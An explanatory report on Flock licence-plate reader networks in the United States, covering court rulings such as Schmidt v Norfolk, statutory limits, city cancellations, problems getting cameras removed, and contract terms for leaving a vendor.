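Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued Norfolk, Virginia, over its network of more than 170 Flock cameras, which had recorded Schmidt's car 526 times and Arrington's 849 times in about four and a half months, or roughly four and six times a day. In *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026), decided on 27 January, the federal district court considered whether they could sue and whether the city's use of plate readers was constitutional. It ruled for the city on constitutionality because the cameras did not capture the whole of people's movements, according to Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026).

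That ruling is understandable, because police got about 25 times as many locations a day from Carpenter's phone as they did from Norfolk's cameras for Schmidt. But even four sightings a day come to hundreds over several months.

The residents appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, and filed their main argument in April (Soyfer and Frommer, *Opening Brief of Appellants*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in July. WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) points out that, unlike the trial judge, the appeals judges will have *Chatrie* to guide them.

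They also have a precedent in their favour, a 2021 ruling by the same appeals court against Baltimore's use of aeroplanes to photograph the city. The court ruled against the programme even though the planes flew only by day, which left gaps in the record. The pictures showed people as dots, but police could combine them with other evidence to work out who they were. Norfolk's strongest reply is that the planes could follow a person continuously for hours, while its cameras record a car only at scattered points.

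### Other courts disagree

In October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, suppressed evidence from a plate search made without a warrant. A deputy had looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate, and got back a month of records with more than 50 sightings in several states. *Federal judge rules warrantless Flock ALPR search unconstitutional as national opposition grows* (Gougherty, 2026) calls the decision potentially significant.

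The following month an Alabama federal judge, Bill Lewis, rejected Hill's reasoning. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis compared each read to a snapshot and said that a court may not speculate about what Flock's system might be able to do in future. Flock says that most decisions in similar cases agree with Lewis. But *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) argues that recent federal and state cases suggest warrantless use of the cameras is unconstitutional.

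The number of sightings doesn't explain the disagreement. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, less than half the rate at which Norfolk recorded Schmidt. The Oklahoma search covered several states, though, and the deputy had almost no reason to make it. Those facts may have made the danger easier to see, but the legal test is supposed to depend on what the records reveal.

San Jose won a similar case in October under California's constitution. A state judge followed an earlier appeal ruling that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*). The lawyers for the groups that sued plan to appeal, arguing that the judge overlooked the Supreme Court's rulings on combining location data (Nishar and Crocker, 2026, *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing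 Ruling*). A federal appeals court in Chicago was also due to consider the Illinois cameras (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*).

A court ruling that required warrants for camera searches would still leave much of the problem unsolved. It would stop searches about loud music, because no judge could find probable cause of a crime. But courts enforce warrant rules mostly by excluding evidence from trials, which doesn't help a family that a school officer tracked but never charged. The Fourth Amendment also doesn't restrict private camera operators acting on their own, such as a homeowners' association or a repossession company.

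### The argument that plates are public

The law requires drivers to display their plates so that other people can read them. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* relies on *Knotts* to argue that cars on public roads are in public view. A police officer may stand on a corner and write down every plate that passes, and it would be odd if doing the same with a camera were unconstitutional. Victims of car theft would also object if police had to delete what their cameras had legally recorded.

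The argument is convincing for a single read. It is much weaker for months of reads from a whole city, because no department could post officers at 170 junctions day and night and then find one car in their notebooks within seconds. Drivers accept that a stranger may see them at a traffic light, but they don't expect to be watched at every light they pass.

A legislature can require a case number for searches or bar immigration searches without proving that a search is unconstitutional, even if it accepts that plates are public. It can also act earlier than a court. If a network becomes unconstitutional only when it captures enough of people's movements, Norfolk could pass that limit by adding cameras, and residents would have to sue again to find out where the limit was.

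### How to judge whether a statute will bind

A councillor or regulator can learn a good deal by testing a bill against the local network before it passes:

1. Compare a month of logged searches with the permitted uses. If every search passes, including those for noise or school places, the bill only approves current practice.
2. Read the definitions with the system's manual open. A rule about records that "identify" a person may miss a plate, as it did in Fairfax County.
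3. Look for phrases such as "as otherwise permitted by law", and ask which other laws they let in.
4. Find out who can grant an exception. Drivers are safer if it takes a legislative vote than if a minister or mayor can sign it.
5. Ask how a driver would learn of a breach, and whether learning of it would be enough to sue. If the bill requires harm, it should specify whether an unlawful search counts.
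6. Work out separately what a breach would cost the officer, the department and the vendor. A penalty for only one of them leaves the others with less reason to check.
7. Find the date on which the bill applies to cameras and contracts that already exist.

Even a strong statute can be amended. A legislature that limits a network to finding stolen cars and missing people can add unpaid fines the next year, and an officer who then searches for debtors is obeying the law. In November 2026, less than a year and a half after Virginia's limits took effect, the state's crime commission backed letting police share plate data more widely. Legislators will have to vote on that change in public, so residents will at least be able to read the bill when the new session opens in January 2027 and object to it.

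## Responding when a network is used beyond its purpose

When an audit or a reporter finds misuse, a town can correct the settings, suspend sharing, switch the cameras off, end the contract, or openly adopt the new use. It should copy the logs first, because it may lose access to them when the contract ends.

### Five responses and their costs

Correcting a setting is quick and keeps the cameras available to the police. It suits an honest mistake, such as a hot-list topic that nobody meant to switch on. But the cameras go on recording, and the town has to trust software that has just failed.

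When a town suspends outside sharing, other police lose access to its cameras, but its own officers can still misuse them. Columbia Heights, Minnesota, stopped sharing outside the state in January 2026 and within it in February, according to Sahan Journal (2026). The mayor still felt there were "too many unknowns", and the city cancelled its contract in June.

A town can switch its cameras off while it finds out how far the problem goes. It loses its stolen-car alerts in the meantime and may have to keep paying for the cameras. In Mountain View, Californian agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board. The police chief shut down all 30 cameras on 2 February 2026, and the council ended the contract three weeks later.

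Ending the contract is the only response that removes the cameras, but it ends the useful searches along with the bad ones. Winston, Oregon, gave up eight cameras that cost $24,000 a year, although police had reported some success with them. Budget cuts and privacy concerns both played a part, according to Higginbottom (2026) in *Another Oregon city ending its Flock cameras contract, despite reporting some success*.

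Openly adopting the new use can be right if residents want it. Buford's school district could ask families at a public meeting to approve residency checks that use only cameras inside the district. The district should stop the searches until it has voted. Otherwise, supporters can point to the searches' results during the debate, and the checks will look cheap because the cameras are already there.

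### How many places have left

The most useful count, from the Institute for Justice (2026), lists 284 local governments that cancelled plate-reader contracts or let them lapse between January 2025 and 22 October 2026. Nearly all the contracts were with Flock. The list leaves out towns that only paused their cameras or changed supplier. It includes more than a dozen that withdrew before their cameras were in use, and it counts Newport, Kentucky, twice, so the true figure may be slightly lower.

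By about the end of August 2026, Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, had counted 214 departures from Flock since 2021, including 90 that month, according to TechSpot (2026). The group's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions, and it dates each entry by the vote or announcement, which can come months before the cameras are turned off. Richmond, Virginia, for example, announced in October 2026 that it would leave Flock, but its contract runs until July 2027.

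Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its products, so 284 would be less than 6% of them. It also says new city partnerships outpaced "nonrenewals" by about ten to one in 2026, without giving either number. Secure Justice counted 165 departures in the first eight months of that year. Ten times as many new partnerships would be 1,650, or about a third of Flock's customer base. Flock may be defining "nonrenewals" more narrowly, since most entries on the institute's list are early terminations, which are not strictly nonrenewals.

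Renewals rarely make the news, and there is no good national count of them. Flock still seems to be growing, but it cut 391 jobs, about 28% of its staff, on 2 December 2026 after slower-than-expected growth, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). It had about 1,600 employees before a round of voluntary departures in October, so it has lost more than a third of its workforce in two months. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) connects the company's troubles to police misuse and cancelled contracts, though Flock did not give misuse as a reason for the cuts.

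### Evanston, Austin and Lynnwood

Evanston, Illinois, deactivated 19 Flock cameras on 26 August 2025, the day after the state announced that federal agents had been given access to Illinois cameras. It also gave Flock a month's notice that it was ending their contract. According to City of Evanston's *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025), the city's police could still search other agencies' data during that month, although Evanston no longer shared its own.

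By 8 September Flock had taken down 15 of the 18 fixed cameras, but it then put all of them back, apparently without the city's permission. Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal* reports that the city sent a cease-and-desist order and covered the cameras. Flock told the newspaper that it hoped to resume the partnership, but did not say when it would remove the equipment.

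If Evanston used Flock's usual 30-day retention setting and the reinstalled cameras recorded nothing, its last reads should have expired on 25 September, the day before the contract ended. The RoundTable had asked Flock about irregularities in the data on Evanston's public portal and got no answer.

Austin had less trouble leaving because it let a pilot contract run out in June 2025, after a public backlash. But its suburbs still had cameras, which could record people driving in and out of the city. Pflugerville, on Austin's north-eastern edge, kept its network until August 2026. A resident's records request then revealed nearly 1.6 million searches by outside agencies (Petrovich, 2026, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*). The city manager had the lenses covered before the council voted to leave. Three more suburbs, Hutto, Leander and Manor,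 followed in September, well over a year after Austin.

Lynnwood, north of Seattle, installed 25 cameras in the summer of 2025. Police switched them off that October after learning that outside agencies could search the system. The Skagit County ruling on license plate images gave the city another reason to leave them off. On 23 February 2026 the council voted 7–0 to end the two-year contract and remove the cameras, according to Hoodline's *Lynnwood Council Boots Flock Cameras After Privacy Uproar* (2026).

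Under a 30-day limit, Lynnwood's reads would have expired long before that vote, but none of the three cities is known to have published proof that its reads are gone. Lynnwood's decision probably reduced the recording of its residents more than Austin's did at first, because neighbouring Mountlake Terrace and Edmonds also cancelled within months. Not all of Evanston's neighbours have cancelled. Atlas of Surveillance's *Glenview Police Department* records that Glenview, a few miles away, renewed its contract for 25 Flock readers in June 2026.

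### Getting the cameras down

Other cities have had similar difficulty to Evanston. Verona, Wisconsin, spent weeks trying to get Flock to collect three cameras. Emails published in 404 Media's *Flock objects to our removing their equipment* show that the company told city staff not to take them down, and that one of its employees was unsure whether Flock could disable them remotely. Verona covered the cameras with bin bags. Dayton, Ohio, did the same, according to 404 Media's *Cities are covering Flock cameras with trash bags*.

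Cambridge, Massachusetts, removed 16 cameras in late October 2025. A month later, Flock's technicians installed two more because nobody had cancelled an old work order. The city called this a material breach and ended the contract (City of Cambridge, 2025). In Grass Valley, California, Flock also reinstalled cameras that the police had removed, allegedly because of an automated system (TechRadar, *Flock’s controversial cameras were removed from this Californian city over privacy concerns*).

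These cases look more like poor record-keeping than defiance, but the effect on drivers is the same. After cameras stayed on despite a city's instructions, the Oregon organiser Ky Fireside told The Record that Flock's system gives a city no way to control when they are running. Covering the lens with a bag is crude, but a town can do it without the vendor's help, and anyone driving past can see that it is covered. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) reports that Plymouth's police chief went further and unplugged the cameras when Flock had given no removal date a month after the city cancelled.

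### What fills the gap

A town that leaves Flock can buy plate readers from another company. Denver gave its contract to Axon in March 2026 (Breached.company (2026)), and MPR News' *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026) describes other cities making the same switch. The ACLU notes that Axon markets itself as the "more ethical" choice. Axon's policies may well be better, but changing suppliers doesn't stop an approved officer from searching for a friend. ACLU's *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026) also warns that Axon, Flock and Motorola all want to become the "operating systems" of police departments. A department that already keeps its body-camera video with Axon would then keep its plate reads there too.

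Some councils have refused a replacement. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that Albany, California, rejected a Motorola contract in September 2026 even though it would have meant fewer cameras than the city had with Flock. Englewood, Colorado, turned down Axon, and Tempe, Arizona, announced it would not look for another supplier.

Even after a city cancels its contract, other organisations' cameras may remain. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract, but other local governments still have cameras inside the city limits. The city of Newburgh, New York, left Flock, but the neighbouring town of the same name stayed. A council's vote also doesn't remove the licence plate readers of homeowners' associations, shops and repossession agents.

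When local governments leave, though, they can weaken the network for those that stay. Richmond's mayor called the tool "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. A detective following a car through ten towns will have gaps in its route if four of them have left. Those gaps make it harder both to trace a stolen car and to follow someone to a clinic.

### Staying on stricter terms

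The Illinois village of Arlington Heights kept its Flock cameras but let the old agreement lapse while officials negotiated a new one intended to prevent unauthorised access to the village's data. The board unanimously approved the new contract on 2 March 2026. Arlington Cardinal's *Arlington Heights, Flock Safety Agree to First Flock Camera System Contract* (2026) describes it as the first in Illinois with penalties for privacy breaches and unauthorised use.

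This is a reasonable response for a town that values the cameras and mainly distrusts the access controls. Negotiating while out of contract also gave the village leverage, since Flock stood to lose a customer. But a penalty deters only breaches that someone is likely to find, so the village still needs to check its logs and settings.

Los Angeles has been using similar leverage. Its police said in July 2026 that they would not renew with Flock because the proposed terms gave the company ownership of the data. The two sides were still negotiating in September, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). Accuracy was also a concern. The city's inspector general had found that in two months police investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles the system had wrongly flagged as stolen.

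Both places demanded better terms by threatening to leave, which may be the strongest pressure a town can put on a vendor. Flock puts little pressure on its customers. Langley said in October that the company would "fire" a customer that knowingly broke the law, but that it had never dropped one over abuse (Constantin (2026), in *Flock’s CEO says it has never dropped a police customer over abuse*).

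### Public pressure as a control

Public anger can work faster than a court or a legislature. Oshkosh, Wisconsin, rescinded its Flock contract one day after approving it, and Ring and Flock dropped their planned link within four days of the Super Bowl advertisement. The opposition also crosses party lines. In late August 2026, the Republican governor of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Florida's transport department barred plate readers from state highways days after criticism from the state's Republican governor.

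Cancellation counts overstate how often residents' objections alone ended a contract. Panama City and Live Oak, in Florida, ended their contracts after the state ordered cameras off its roads, and Hewitt, Texas, cited the loss of state funding. Other places left because of cost or poor results. St. Louis County, Minnesota, decided not to renew after thieves took half its cameras.

Cancellations don't measure public opinion. Davidson County, North Carolina, cancelled after 14 people spoke against the cameras at a hearing. They may have represented most of the county, but a council would need a proper survey to know. Pressure on doorbell companies is even harder to measure, because each owner decides alone and Ring has not published how many left or switched features off after the advertisement.

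Pressure also depends on somebody finding out how the network is being used. Pflugerville's council acted because one resident asked for the search logs. If those logs had shown less, or had belonged to a private association, the outside searches might have continued. Public search logs therefore help limit misuse by letting voters see it and object, even if no auditor reads them.

It is too early to know whether the pressure will last. The Institute for Justice lists more than 80 cancellations in each of August and September 2026, but only 30 in the first 22 days of October. Late reports may raise the October figure, and large cities were still cancelling. The campaign site DeFlock The USA reports in *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026) that San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its cameras.

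A council that shuts down a camera network can make the decision harder to reverse after public attention fades. El Paso, Texas, shut down 150 cameras and barred city officials from installing more without a council vote. Bolivar, Missouri, and Sedona, Arizona, banned plate readers altogether. A ban is simpler to enforce, but El Paso's rule lets a later council vote publicly to approve a narrow use.

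### Contract terms for leaving

A town has most bargaining power before it signs or renews. The terms below address problems that other places met on the way out.

| Term | What to require | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | The town may disable, cover or unplug any camera at once | Flock told Verona not to remove its cameras |
| Removal date | All cameras down within 30 days of notice, after which the town may remove them at the vendor's expense; all open work orders cancelled | Plymouth got no date; Cambridge got two new cameras |
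| Deletion with proof | The town receives its full search logs, then the vendor erases all reads and backups and certifies how many remain for each date | Expiry settings alone don't prove deletion |
| No reuse | The town owns the data, and the vendor may not keep it, sell it or train software on it | Ownership held up a deal in Los Angeles |
| Unauthorised sharing | The town may leave immediately without a fee, and the vendor pays a fixed sum for each breach | Mountain View's settings admitted agencies it had not approved |
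| Renewal | The contract ends unless the council votes to extend it | Cohasset, Massachusetts, had to vote before an automatic renewal |

As long as a contract requires notice to prevent renewal, somebody should put the notice deadline in the council's calendar. *New Bedford confirms it won't renew Flock license-plate reader contract* (Bianchi, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts city gave written notice on 8 October 2026 for a contract that expired on 12 November. A town that misses its deadline may have to pay for another term or negotiate its way out.

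The deletion clause doesn't cover results that outside agencies saved from searches such as Pflugerville's 1.6 million. A town can use its logs to identify those agencies and ask each one to delete the results it no longer needs, though most wouldn't have to agree.
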